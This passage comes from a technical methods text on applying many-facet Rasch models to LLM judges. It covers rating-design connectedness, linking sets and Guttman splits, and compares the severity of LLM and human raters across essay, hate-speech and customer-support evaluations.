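In the chain, A and C share no outputs, but both can be compared with B and therefore with each other. The last plan uses a *linking set*, meaning outputs that several raters score so that the raters' severities can be compared. Here the set is only output 1, but a real linking set needs more than one output because a single output gives little information about any rater's severity.

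Comparisons along a chain become less precise as the chain gets longer, because each link adds error. *There's More to Groove than Bass in Electronic Dance Music* used a chain of 99 raters. Each rater scored four pieces of music, sharing two with the previous rater and two with the next, and the last rater was linked back to the first. If a comparison between neighbours has a standard error of $s$, a comparison between raters 1 and 50 has a standard error of about $5s$, because they are 49 links apart in one direction and 50 in the other. The data are connected well enough to estimate the musical pieces as a group, but the estimated difference between two distant raters would be rough.

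Connectedness can also depend on accidents of scheduling, as McManus and colleagues found with the Royal Colleges' clinical examination. Marking together links two examiners, but each candidate sat the examination at one centre, where the examiners worked with each other. The researchers treated anyone who resat as a new candidate, so only examiners who worked at more than one centre or sitting could link the groups.

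There were enough of these examiners across nine sittings between 2001 and 2004 to connect all 142,030 marks. The researchers also tried three sets of three sittings, and each set was connected. Two sittings were sometimes too few. The first and ninth were connected, but the eighth and ninth split into 19 disjoint subsets. Marks from a single task also split into subsets, probably because a candidate met ten examiners over the whole examination but only two at any one task.

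Linking sittings in this way assumes that examiners are about as severe in one sitting as in the next. McManus and colleagues tested this by estimating severity separately for the first four sittings and the last five. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.46 across the 749 examiners who appeared in both, and at 0.60 for the 157 who had seen at least 200 candidates. They judged the second figure compatible with stable severities, given the error expected in each estimate. An LLM judge can link two rounds of evaluation if its severity is also about the same in both, but this condition fails if the provider changes the model in between. Sunkavalli compared versions of the same judge in five cases and found that severity had shifted in all five.

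### Overlap that leaves a gap

Even when every judge scores every output, the distances sometimes can't be estimated. *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* (Linacre, 2013) illustrates this with four people answering four questions. The same pattern can arise when four judges each score four outputs as 1 (pass) or 0 (fail).

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Judge D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
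| Output 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Output 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Output 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The problem with these scores is easy to miss because every output and every judge has both passes and fails. But no judge fails output 1 or 2 while passing output 3 or 4. If outputs 1 and 2 move up the scale together with the severe judges, C and D, the scores that C and D gave to outputs 1 and 2 keep their probabilities, because quality and severity have risen equally. The scores that A and B gave to outputs 3 and 4 also keep theirs, because none of these moved. But the model now gives outputs 1 and 2 a better chance of passing with A and B, who passed them both, and gives outputs 3 and 4 a worse chance with C and D, who failed them both. The fit keeps improving the further they move, so the best estimate of the distance is infinite.

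Linacre calls this a *Guttman split*, after the psychometrician Louis Guttman. Larger distances always fit the data better in a Guttman split, whereas every distance fits disconnected data equally well. Collecting more scores under the same plan will usually fix the split, because a judge will eventually pass a generally weaker output and fail a stronger one.

Guttman splits are easy to miss. Linacre worked for ten years with scores that nine judges had given to 80 Olympic skating performances before noticing that they contained one. The top five performances had received only 5.8s and 5.9s, and none of the others had received more than 5.8. The only symptom was that the estimation took more than 700 iterations to converge, when about 20 is normal. In AI evaluation, a split is most likely in a small pilot that compares a very strong system with a very weak one. The strong system there is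 clearly better, but the scores don't show by how many logits.

### How much overlap is enough

Connectedness guarantees only that an estimate exists. Hombo, Donoghue and Thayer (2001) compared rater designs in *A Simulation Study of the Effect of Rater Designs on Ability Estimation*. Crossed designs gave the least bias and small standard errors. Nested designs gave biased ability estimates for examinees whose raters were the most extreme. This bias agrees with the algebra, because nothing in a nested design keeps an extreme rater's severity out of the estimates for that rater's examinees. Spiral designs, which rotate raters so that examinees get different combinations of them, were "surprisingly robust" to rater tendencies.

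Linking sets seem to work even when they are small. Wind and Jones (2018), in *The Stabilizing Influences of Linking Set Size and Model–Data Fit*, simulated large examinations with sparse links. They varied the number of examinees in the linking set, their ability, and how well their scores fitted the model. Estimates for examinees and tasks hardly changed, and those for raters were also robust, but more sensitive to the size of the linking set. *Determining the influence of different linking patterns* reports that estimates from three, six and eight linking performances per rater correlated at 0.99 or above. It also cites a study by Wind and others in which consistency declined steadily as the links became fewer. According to the paper, there is very little evidence for the common guidance that 7% of the data is enough for linking.

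Evidence from real examinations agrees with these simulations. In *Strengthening the Ties That Bind*, all raters in a session of the Test of Spoken English scored six benchmark recordings as well as their normal work. Even subsets of the six were enough to place all raters and examinees on one scale. In a later simulation by Wind and Jones, *The Effects of Incomplete Rating Designs in Combination With Rater Effects*, analysts could detect severe, lenient and middle-seeking raters under spiral designs and two kinds of linked design, though some indicators worked better with one design than another.

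In *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023) studied how best to use a limited number of additional scores, the question evaluators are most likely to face. When most examinees have only one rater, standard errors are smallest if all raters score the same linking set. Giving every examinee two raters reduces standard errors further but requires more scores. With two raters per examinee, standard errors were slightly smaller when each rater shared many examinees with two colleagues than when each shared one examinee with many colleagues. This is the opposite of what the arithmetic of the 99-rater chain suggests for a large panel.

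An evaluator shouldn't judge the strength of the links by the standard errors that Facets reports. If those errors don't change when the links disappear altogether, they can't be a good guide to how weak the links are. A more informative check is to drop one linking output at a time, refit the model, and see how far the estimated severities move. The linking outputs should also vary in quality, so that at least some of them receive different scores from different judges.

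LLM judges make most of this economising unnecessary. Sunkavalli used a crossed design in which 12 judges scored every essay repeatedly, producing over 100,000 scoring events, more than a human panel could realistically produce. Calling one judge repeatedly doesn't link it to the others, though, so different judges must score some of the same outputs. In AI evaluations, the missing links are usually between the LLM judges and the human scorers, whose time is limited, or between evaluations that different teams ran with different judges.

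### Linking through systems instead of outputs

The designs so far give each output its own quality, so judges can be linked only through outputs that they share. An output that one judge alone has scored tells the analyst nothing about that judge's severity, because its quality can take whatever value the score requires. If the evaluator gives a single quality $\theta_s$ to each system and a difficulty $\delta_p$ to each prompt, the model becomes

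$$\ln\frac{P_{spjk}}{P_{spj(k-1)}} = \theta_s - \delta_p - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

Two judges can now be linked without sharing any outputs, provided that they have scored different outputs from the same systems.

Linacre (1997), in *Judging Plans and Facets*, shows that the separation can be made with few scores. In a College Board data set, 12 judges each scored three essays by each of 32 examinees, giving 1,152 ratings. Linacre first cuts these to 180 with a rotating plan, then to 96, or 8% of the total. In the smallest plan, only one judge rates each essay, no judge sees the same examinee twice, and each judge rates eight essays, two or three on each topic. Winsteps' *Subset connection demonstration* confirms that the 96 ratings are connected. An AI evaluation could copy this plan with 32 systems, three prompts and 12 judges, and score each output once.

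Part of the plan shows how the comparison works. Judges 1 and 2 both scored examinees 14 and 28, but on different essays.

| Examinee | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 6 (essay C) | 3 (essay B) |
| 28 | 4 (essay B) | 3 (essay C) |

Judge 1 gave examinee 14's essay C three points more than Judge 2 gave the same examinee's essay B, but essay C might have been easier. For examinee 28, Judge 1 scored essay B and Judge 2 scored essay C, and Judge 1 gave one point more. Averaging the two differences cancels the difference in difficulty between the essays and suggests that Judge 1 is two points more lenient.

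That conclusion is wrong. In the complete data, where both judges rated all 96 essays, Judge 1's ratings average 4.1 and Judge 2's 4.9, so Judge 1 is more severe. The four ratings were misleading because people don't write equally well every time, and judges aren't perfectly consistent. The model would combine this comparison with indirect ones through the other judges, which helps, but each of those also relies on only a few ratings. Linacre acknowledges that the smallest plan gives low precision.

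The plan also requires the stronger assumption that a system's quality stays the same across prompts after adjusting for each prompt's difficulty. A system that is unusually good at programming and poor at poetry violates it. If the evaluator assigns outputs to judges at random, this unevenness only adds noise. But if one judge gets most of the programming outputs, the model will count the system's strength in programming as that judge's leniency. Human candidates are uneven too. McManus and colleagues found many candidates of middling ability whose marks fitted the model poorly, and thought this was probably because they were better at some clinical tasks than at others.

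This model also treats two judges' scores of the same output as independent evidence about the system, even though both scores depend on the quality of that particular output. The standard errors will be too small unless the analyst adds a term for how far each output departs from its system's general quality.

Systems and prompts can be disconnected in the same way as outputs and judges. In one of Linacre's examples, two judges and three scoring items overlap thoroughly, but four people do only task X and another four do only task Y. The second group scores higher, and no analysis of these data can determine whether its members are more able or task Y is easier. An evaluator who tests one system on last year's prompts and another on this year's has the same problem, no matter how many judges score both systems.

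Comparing a new batch of systems with an old one therefore requires some common judges and some common prompts. *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* (Uto, 2020) examines a method in which the analyst fixes the common raters and tasks at the values estimated in the first test, and estimates everything in the second test relative to them. This is called *anchoring*. Uto notes that Linacre recommended at least five common raters and five common tasks but gave no basis for these numbers. Two tests can do without links only if their examinees, raters and tasks have the same distributions, which Uto points out is not always true in practice.

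### When severity cancels out

An evaluator who only wants to rank systems often doesn't need to correct for severity if the design is crossed. The same judges score every output on the same criteria, so the panel's leniency or severity shifts all the scores in the same direction. Because the Rasch model depends only on totals, it ranks the outputs exactly as their raw totals do. The estimated severities are still useful for finding unusual judges and deciding what a pass mark means.

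Differences in judge leniency distort comparisons between systems when each system is scored by a different mix of judges. Suppose two systems produce only outputs of quality 1.0, which a lenient judge passes with probability 0.79 and a severe one with probability 0.50. If the lenient judge scores 80% of the first system's outputs and 20% of the second's, and the severe judge scores the rest, the expected pass rates are 73% and 56%. In a crossed design, where both judges score every output, both rates would be 64%.

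Systems can be compared fairly without a fully crossed design, as long as each judge scores all the systems on the same set of prompts. Different judges can have different sets, even with no prompts in common. The analyst then can't separate a judge's severity from the difficulty of that judge's prompts, but this doesn't bias the comparison because both affect all the systems equally.

Severity usually leaves the ranking of systems intact, but it can reverse the ranking when one system is much less consistent than another, because a system's average score depends on the spread of its quality as well as the mean. Suppose all of system X's outputs have quality 1, while half of system Y's have quality 3 and the other half −1.5, so that Y's average is 0.75. On a pass-or-fail criterion of difficulty 0, a very lenient judge with severity −2 would pass 95% of X's outputs and 81% of Y's. A very severe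 judge with severity 2 would pass 27% of X's and 38% of Y's. The ranking reverses even though each judge treats both systems alike. Such reversals will be uncommon among similar systems, but they are a good reason to look at the spread of scores as well as the mean.

Approximate balance also limits how much an adjustment can change the results. Each candidate in the Royal Colleges' examination received 14 marks from ten examiners, whose differences in severity largely averaged out. The raw and adjusted marks correlated at 0.991, and the adjustment would have changed the result for 4.1% of candidates, turning 263 fails into passes and 156 passes into fails. The share was 17.3% in TestDaF, where the listed examinees had only two raters each, but TestDaF also has more than one boundary that an examinee can cross. McManus and colleagues suggest pairing severe examiners with lenient ones and continuing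 to use raw marks, which they think may be more effective and easier to justify than adjusting the marks.

### Fifteen raters and nineteen summarisation systems

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish show in detail how adjusting for raters changed a ranking of AI systems. Their data come from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI study that trained language models to write summaries that people preferred. Fifteen trained raters produced 6,312 ratings of news article summaries, scoring accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality from 1 to 7. The summaries came from 19 sources, including variants of OpenAI's models, the T5 model, human writers, and a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article.

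The raters didn't agree closely. On the 371 summaries that at least two people had scored, quadratically weighted kappa ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. Most raters gave many 7s, which lowers kappa, but Raters 04, 10 and 12 gave fewer. These three were also relatively severe according to the model, and Rater 10 often used the middle of the scale.

In the raw scores, T5 ranked first among the models, followed by a model that OpenAI had trained on human-written news summaries and then the larger of two models trained with human feedback. After the adjustment, the two human-feedback models moved ahead of all the other models and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw scores misrepresent how the systems compare, because some had lenient raters and others had harsh ones.

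They also tried to include the system as a facet, but could not estimate that model because of what they call identification issues. A likely reason is that each summary belongs to only one system, so adding a constant to a system's quality and subtracting it from all of that system's summaries leaves the predictions unchanged. The Winsteps documentation describes the same ambiguity in a model with separate terms for a student and the student's gender. One remedy it gives is to leave gender out of the model and average the students' estimates afterwards. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish could have done the same by analysing all the summaries together and then averaging the results for each system.

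Instead, they fitted a separate model to each of the 19 systems. Each fit has its own origin, and the paper reports no step that links the 19 scales. It warns that the raw scores and the two kinds of model estimate are not on comparable scales, but treats the ranking of systems within each as meaningful. For the adjusted estimates, the ranking is valid only if all 19 fits happen to have the same origin. For example, if the software set the average severity to zero in each fit, the origins would match only if the raters were, on average, equally severe towards every system. The paper doesn't state how the origins were set.

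The results add to this concern. The larger human-feedback model rose in the ranking, which the paper attributes to raters who appear to have been severe. But a shift in that fit's origin would also produce high severity together with high quality, because it adds the same constant to both. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether the system's raters were unusually harsh or the scale had a different zero.

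The scoring plan also makes the paper's explanation unlikely. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they were given, so nearly the same mix of raters should have scored every system. In Stiennon and colleagues' table of average overall quality, T5 scored 5.92, the larger human-feedback model 5.25 and the smaller one 4.86. Differences in the mix of raters would have had to turn an advantage for the smaller model over T5 into a deficit of more than a point on a seven-point scale. The larger human-feedback model also rose from third to second in a simpler analysis with no rater parameters, so at least some of the movement is not due to severity.

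Each fit may also have too few links between raters. The model gives each summary its own quality, so raters are linked only by scoring the same summary. The paper also counts raters who scored different summaries of the same article as part of its case that the raters are linked, but those scores don't connect them in this model. The 371 summaries with more than one rater average about 20 per system. If each of these had two raters, connecting 15 raters would take at least 14 summaries, with the pairs suitably arranged. Some of the 19 fits could therefore contain disconnected subsets, and the paper doesn't report checking for them.

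The adjusted ranking is therefore weak evidence that the human-feedback models wrote better summaries than T5, and the raw ranking is safer to rely on. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish present their results as a proof of concept, and some of those results don't depend on the missing links. For instance, Rater 10 used the scale unusually compared with other raters in the same fit, and did so across many systems. A single analysis of all the summaries could test the new ranking. Even if some raters remained disconnected in that analysis, the unknown constants would mostly shift all 19 summaries of an article together, which wouldn't change the differences between systems.

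*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* fits human and LLM raters separately, which creates a similar limitation. Each fit can rank the summaries as its own raters judged them, and the two rankings can be compared. But if the same summary had an estimate of 1.0 on the human scale and 1.5 on the LLM scale, this would not show that the LLM raters were more lenient, because each scale has its own zero. Measuring the difference in leniency would require analyzing both groups together, with some summaries scored by both.

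## How much do LLM judges differ in severity, and when does it matter?

LLM judges scoring the same work can differ in severity by a fifth of the scoring range, even when their scores correlate about equally well with human scores. The differences are clearly large in some settings, but most of the evidence comes from LLMs scoring text that people wrote, so the size of the differences for AI outputs is less certain.

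### Twelve judges on the same essays

Sunkavalli ran the largest of these studies, with 2,377 student essays. Of those, 977 are Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and are scored on five criteria worth up to 200 points each. The other 1,400 are English essays from ASAP, a public data set released in 2012. The 12 judges were six versions of Anthropic's Claude, three Amazon Nova models, two Meta Llama models and Qwen3-32B. Each judge scored every Portuguese essay at least three times. Eleven did the same for the English essays, because one Claude version had become unavailable by then. Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the scores.

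On the Portuguese essays, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them. The other ten judges fell between these two, all also below the human scores. The data set doesn't identify the human raters. The spread between the most lenient and most severe judges is 219 points out of 1,000, with a 95% interval of 212 to 226, so the choice of essays has little effect on it. The table shows six of the judges.

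| Judge | Average difference from human scores | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

All 12 correlations lie between 0.47 and 0.56. Opus 4.6 has the highest correlation and Nova Lite the lowest, but they are almost equally severe. Llama 4 Maverick and Sonnet 4.6 have the same correlation but differ in severity by 149 points. The correlations are low partly because the human scores are noisy. On the English essays, the best judges' correlation with one human scorer ranged from 0.51 to 0.69 across essay sets, while the correlation between the two human scorers ranged from 0.62 to 0.77.

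Sunkavalli also divided the variance of the Portuguese scores among its sources. Differences between essays on the same topic accounted for 56.7%, and differences in severity between judges for 16.7%. Another 14.3% came from judges disagreeing about particular essays, 7.8% from repeated calls to the same judge, and the remaining 4.5% from the essay topics. Severity would account for a larger share if the outputs were all of similar quality, as they may be when an evaluator compares several strong systems.

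The many-facet model contributes little to these findings. Every judge scored every essay, so simple averages already put the judges in order of severity, and two ways of fitting the model gave the same order. The model also fits the scores poorly. Infit values between 0.11 and 0.78 mean that the scores have less random variation than the model predicts, probably because a judge that scores five criteria in one call doesn't score them independently. Sunkavalli therefore treats the model as a description and reports severity mainly in points, which are a safer guide than the spread of 2.72 logits.

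### Do trained people differ less?

Two trained human scorers also scored each English essay, so the judges can be compared with people. On the four essay sets, the gap between the most severe and the most lenient judge was 33%, 22%, 15% and 23% of the scoring range. The two human scorers differed in severity by 1% or less on every set. A gap between the extremes of 11 judges will naturally be wider than a gap between two people, so Sunkavalli also compared the standard deviations of severity, which were 8 to 15 times as large for the judges as for the human scorers.

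All 11 judges were more severe than the human scorers on all four sets. On the set where the judges differed least from each other, they were, as a group, furthest from the human scorers, and their scores were lower by 24% to 39% of the range. An evaluator with only the judges' scores might have taken their relative agreement as a good sign.

The ratio of 8 to 15 is less certain than the spread itself, because two people are too few to estimate reliably how much people differ. Such a ratio was unstable in an older study, *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2025). Ten LLMs and two certified human scorers marked 120 Chinese texts by 30 American college students on a scale from 0 to 6. For the overall scores, the LLMs' severities ranged from −0.37 logits (ChatGPT 3.5) to 1.25 (Gemini 2.0), with standard errors of 0.11. The two people were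 at −0.20 and −0.81, so the standard deviation of the LLMs' severities was only about 1.1 times that of the two people's. But when the same raters scored the same texts on three separate traits, the two people were only 0.08 logits apart, which raises the ratio to about 6.

Jiao and colleagues' results are mostly of historical interest, because the models are old and one of the two human scorers supplied the LLMs' scoring examples. In the journal version, *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring* (2026), they add that the sample is too small to rank the LLMs.

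Other trained examiners have differed far more than the ASAP scorers. Two of Eckes's TestDaF examiners were 2.85 logits apart, slightly more than the 2.72 logits between Sunkavalli's most lenient and most severe judges. Logits from separate analyses aren't strictly comparable, because their size depends on how consistent the scores are. Even so, the TestDaF gap suggests that LLM judges don't always differ more than trained people do. The ASAP figure would also understate human differences if several people shared each "scorer" role, because their individual severities would partly average out.

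People who train together on a narrow task can come to score with almost the same severity. Shin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Psychometric Framework for Context-Conditional Evaluation of LLM Tutoring in Programming Education*, asked two experts to score 249 answers from CodeHelp, an LLM tutor for programming students, on five yes-or-no criteria. The experts practised on 20 answers and discussed their disagreements before scoring the full set. Their estimated severities were −0.036 and 0.036 logits. Their raw scores were also close, with one expert giving a "yes" 64% of the time and the other 63%.

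The criterion difficulties in the same analysis are harder to accept. Shin and colleagues report that the two criteria about diagnosing the student's mistake were the hardest, at about 1.5 logits, and that providing guidance was average, at 0. But the experts gave a "yes" for diagnosis about half the time and for guidance only 40% of the time. In a crossed design like this one, the criterion with fewer passes must come out as harder. Their model also includes a term for whether the student supplied enough information, but it is too small to explain the discrepancy. The finding about the experts' severity is therefore more reliable than the finding about what the tutor does badly.

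### Nine LLMs on a scale built by people

A pair of human scorers can't show how an LLM's severity compares with that of people in general. Sachdeva and Boudol could estimate this because they had ratings of 50,070 social media comments by 11,143 people. The raters answered ten questions about each comment they saw, ranging from whether its sentiment was negative to whether it called for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol first used the human answers alone to estimate how hateful each comment was and how difficult each question was. They then fixed these values and estimated the severities of nine LLMs, along with new thresholds, using 70 comments that each had more than 200 human annotations. That many annotations make a comment's human score precise, so chance differences among annotators are unlikely to explain a gap between an LLM and people.

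Higher scores here mean more hateful comments, so a severe rater is one who is slow to call a comment hateful. All nine LLMs were less severe than the median person, so they flagged hate speech more readily. GPT-5.4 was closest to the median at −0.18 logits, and Llama 3.3 70B was furthest at −1.27. The 1.09-logit difference means that Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were about three times GPT-5.4's for the same comment and question. The prompt format may explain much of Llama's position, because its estimate rose to −0.11 when it answered the questions one at a time.

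Sachdeva and Boudol repeated the analysis with 33 models. Models that scored higher on a general capability index tended to flag comments less readily, with a correlation of 0.52. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest several possible reasons, including changes in training over time and better judgment in more capable models, but the correlation doesn't show which of these reasons apply.

They also fitted the model to the nine LLMs' ratings of 5,990 comments without using any human values, as an evaluator with no human scores would have to do. The resulting scores ranked the comments in much the same order as the human-based scores, with a rank correlation of 0.916. At the mild end, the questions about respect, insults and attacks had similar spacing on both scales. But the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide were much further apart on the LLM scale, which suggests that LLMs need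 stronger evidence before they answer "yes" to these. The general question of whether a comment is hate speech was relatively easier for LLMs than for people.

Sachdeva and Boudol lined up the two scales at the sentiment question to draw them side by side. Using another question would have moved all the human difficulties up or down together, so it wouldn't have changed the difference in spacing. More consistent answers from the LLMs could have stretched their scale, but that would probably have widened the gaps at the mild end too.

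An LLM-only scale may therefore be good enough for ranking comments, but a cut-off chosen on the human scale would not mean the same thing on it. An LLM-only scale also can't show where the LLMs stand relative to people. An analyst could see that Llama flagged comments more readily than GPT-5.4 did, but not that both flagged them more readily than the median person. The anchored analysis shows this, but it assumes that the human difficulties also apply to LLMs. The different spacing indicates that this is only partly true, so each LLM's severity is an average over questions that it treats differently.

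### From human writing to AI outputs

In the studies by Sunkavalli, Sachdeva and Boudol, and Jiao and colleagues, the LLMs scored human writing. Shin and colleagues studied AI outputs, but only people scored them. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, 17 small open-weight LLMs, which anyone can download, scored 1,600 AI-generated summaries from 16 summarisation systems on four criteria.

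| Study | Material scored | Raters | Severity result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunkavalli | 2,377 student essays | 12 LLMs, compared with human scores | 219 of 1,000 points between extremes (Portuguese essays) |
| Sachdeva and Boudol | 70 social media comments | 9 LLMs, compared with over 200 people per comment | −1.27 to −0.18 logits, all below the median person |
| Jiao and colleagues | 120 student texts | 10 LLMs and 2 people | LLMs −0.37 to 1.25 logits, people −0.81 and −0.20 |
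| Shin and colleagues | 249 AI tutoring answers | 2 people | 0.07 logits apart |
| *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* | 1,600 AI summaries | 17 LLMs and 8 people | Individual severities not given |

None of these studies gives the severities of individual LLM judges for AI outputs. The study of summaries shows that adjusting for severity does not guarantee human-like rankings. The judges' quality estimates had a separation reliability of 0.95, so as a panel they distinguished very consistently between summaries, but these estimates correlated with the human ones at only 0.37. The rank correlation rose to 0.69 when the researchers kept only the seven largest judges and compared them with the three human experts, leaving out five crowd workers. The low figure therefore came partly from the smaller judges and partly from the crowd workers.

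Evidence about severity for AI outputs has to come from studies that didn't use the Rasch model. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful of these. It tested 17 systems on 500 simulated customer-support conversations each, and five LLM judges scored every conversation. GPT-5.5 was usually the most severe judge and Gemma 4 31B the most lenient. GPT-5.4, the best system, passed 33.8% of its conversations when GPT-5.5 was the judge and 58.6% when Gemma was.

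The gap between these two judges' pass rates ranged from 2.6 percentage points for the weakest system to 26.6 for GPT-5.4-nano. If we convert the pass rates to log-odds, the gap is between 1.0 and 1.5 logits for 15 of the 17 systems, which is roughly what the Rasch model predicts for two judges who differ by a constant severity. The conversion is approximate because it treats all of a system's outputs as equally good. The gap is about 2 logits for the other two systems, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, so general severity doesn't fully explain how these judges scored them.

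Severity matters less when a question has a clear answer. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested 60 judge designs that classified AI answers as accurate or inaccurate, and their average accuracy was 96.5%. Changing the judge model altered accuracy by an average of 1.2 percentage points and the study's measure of leniency by 23.2. Despite the leniency figure, two judges that are each 96.5% accurate on the same answers can differ by at most 7 points in the share they accept. On ambiguous answers, the average accuracy gap between models rose to 12.7 points, which allows much larger differences in severity.

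These studies don't show whether LLM judges are generally more lenient than people, so it would be unsafe to assume either direction for a new evaluation. Nearly all the judges were more severe than the human scorers on Sunkavalli's essays, and so were eight of Jiao and colleagues' ten judges on overall scores. But *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) compared five judges with human experts on 302 AI responses and found that four were more lenient than the experts. The fifth, GPT-5.4, scored responses about 1 percentage point lower than the experts on average. Most of the criteria in that rubric penalised errors, so a judge that overlooked errors would have appeared lenient. The essay studies used different rubrics, different human scorers and mostly different models, any of which could explain the opposite result.

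### Rankings and pass marks

Whether a difference in severity matters depends on how the evaluator uses the scores. In a comparative use, the same judges score every system, and the evaluator asks which system is best. In an absolute use, the evaluator interprets a system's score by itself, for example to decide whether it reaches a pass mark.

In Laskar and colleagues' results, all five judges ranked GPT-5.4 first, GPT-5.4-mini second and Gemini 2.5 Flash third, so an evaluator who wanted the best system could have used any of them. The judges agreed less about the middle of the table, where two placed GPT-5 above GPT-5.4-nano and three placed it below.

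Suppose a company deploys a system only if it passes at least half of the conversations. With GPT-5, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, no system qualifies. With Qwen3.6 27B, GPT-5.4 just qualifies at 50.2%, and with Gemma, three systems do. Laskar and colleagues had no human scores to show which judge was right. Their definition of a pass also magnifies differences in severity. Among other conditions, a conversation had to score at least 4 out of 5 for following the required workflow. On this criterion, GPT-5.4 averaged 3.25 with GPT-5.5 as the judge and 4.03 with Gemma, so many of its conversations probably fell just short of 4 with GPT-5.5 but reached it with Gemma.

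Some comparisons rely on absolute scores, so the judge's severity affects them. If one team published Gemini 2.5 Flash's pass rate as judged by Gemma (50.6%) and another published GPT-5.4's as judged by GPT-5.5 (33.8%), readers would conclude that Gemini was better, although all five judges rated GPT-5.4 higher. The same error can occur when an evaluator changes the judge between two rounds of testing. The size of a lead also depends on the judge, even when the order doesn't. GPT-5.4 led GPT-5-nano by 31.6 points according to GPT-5.5 and by 45.2 according to Gemma.

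Comparing two essays is more accurate when the same judge scores both, because the judge's severity cancels out. Sunkavalli's variance figures give the size of this gain for two ENEM essays on the same topic, each scored once. The error in the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 139 points if different judges from the panel score them, and about 103 if the same judge scores both. Real differences between essays on the same topic have a standard deviation of about 166 points, so even a single judge will often rank two essays wrongly. These errors are measured against the average of the 12 judges, so they don't include any fault that all the judges share.

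Sunkavalli also tested whether severity affects which judge looks best. Evaluators often prefer the judge with the highest weighted kappa against human scores, and a severe judge might rank low only because its scores are too low overall. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's severity on a random half of the Portuguese essays, subtracted it from that judge's scores on the other half, and ranked the judges again. Sixteen of the 66 pairs changed order, but the largest reversal was only 0.029 in kappa. Sunkavalli then shuffled the corrections among the judges to see what chance would produce. A reversal would have had to exceed 0.107 to stand out from the shuffled results, so Sunkavalli found no evidence that severity changes the ranking of judges.

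This was a weak test, as Sunkavalli acknowledges. The top five judges had kappas between 0.336 and 0.367, and the smallest reversal the test could detect was more than three times that range. Severity could therefore have reordered all five undetected.

The null result also concerns a ranking of judges by their agreement with human scores. Sunkavalli's judges scored only student essays, so the test provides no evidence about whether a judge's severity can change the ranking of AI systems by output quality.

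## Is a judge's leniency the same everywhere?

The basic many-facet model gives each judge a single severity, subtracting the same number of logits for every output. But an LLM judge's severity changes with the criterion, the prompt and the model version, and some judges score their own outputs more generously. A severity estimate is therefore an average over the conditions of one evaluation and may not hold in another.

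### Adding an interaction term

To let a judge's severity differ between criteria, an analyst adds an interaction term $\mu_{ij}$ to the basic equation:

$$\ln\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \beta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k - \mu_{ij}$$

In the extended model, the severity of judge $j$ on criterion $i$ is $\alpha_j + \mu_{ij}$. Suppose judge A is 1.0 logit more lenient than judge B on clarity but 0.2 logits more severe on accuracy. The basic model would capture only the average difference, with A 0.4 logits more lenient. In the extended model, the interaction terms $\mu_{ij}$ are −0.3 for A and 0.3 for B on clarity, with the signs reversed on accuracy. A's leniency relative to B is then 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 on clarity and 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on accuracy.

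The interaction terms usually have to sum to zero for each judge and for each criterion. Otherwise, moving a constant from a judge's interaction terms to the judge's general severity would not change the model's predictions. Under this constraint, if every judge is unusually strict on one criterion, that shared strictness becomes part of the criterion's difficulty.

To check the overlap, an analyst can treat each combination of judge and criterion as a separate rater and see whether the data are still connected. If each judge scores its outputs on all the criteria, the new terms need no extra links, because each output connects that judge's combinations. But they need more scores to be estimated as precisely as the judge's overall leniency. With five criteria, each combination has only a fifth of the judge's scores, so its standard error is about 2.2 times as large.

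Interactions between judges and systems need more overlap, because each output comes from only one system. Write $\mu_{sj}$ for the extra severity of judge $j$ towards system $s$. Adding a constant $c$ to the quality of all of that system's outputs, and to every judge's interaction term for the system, changes no prediction:

$$(\theta_n + c) - \beta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k - (\mu_{sj} + c) = \theta_n - \beta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k - \mu_{sj}$$

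The linking set therefore has to include outputs from every system, and even then only the zero-sum convention fixes $c$. Here the convention makes a substantial assumption, that the panel as a whole is not biased for or against any system. We can tell from the scores whether one judge favours a system more than the other judges do, but not whether the whole panel favours it.

If all the judges score all the systems on the same criteria, an interaction between judge and criterion shifts every system's scores in much the same way. An interaction between judge and system shifts some systems' scores more than others, so it is the more serious threat to a ranking.

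### Criteria and content

Sachdeva and Boudol's hate-speech study tested whether leniency varied by criterion and by content. With the comments and questions still fixed at their human values, they added a term for each of the 90 combinations of nine LLMs and ten questions. Thirty of these terms were statistically significant. The paper doesn't say what cutoff it used for that count, but its figures mark terms starting at p < 0.1, and about nine of the 90 would reach that level by chance.

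In line with the LLM-only scale, all nine LLMs labeled comments as hate speech more readily than their overall severity predicted, and were generally stricter than predicted on the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide.

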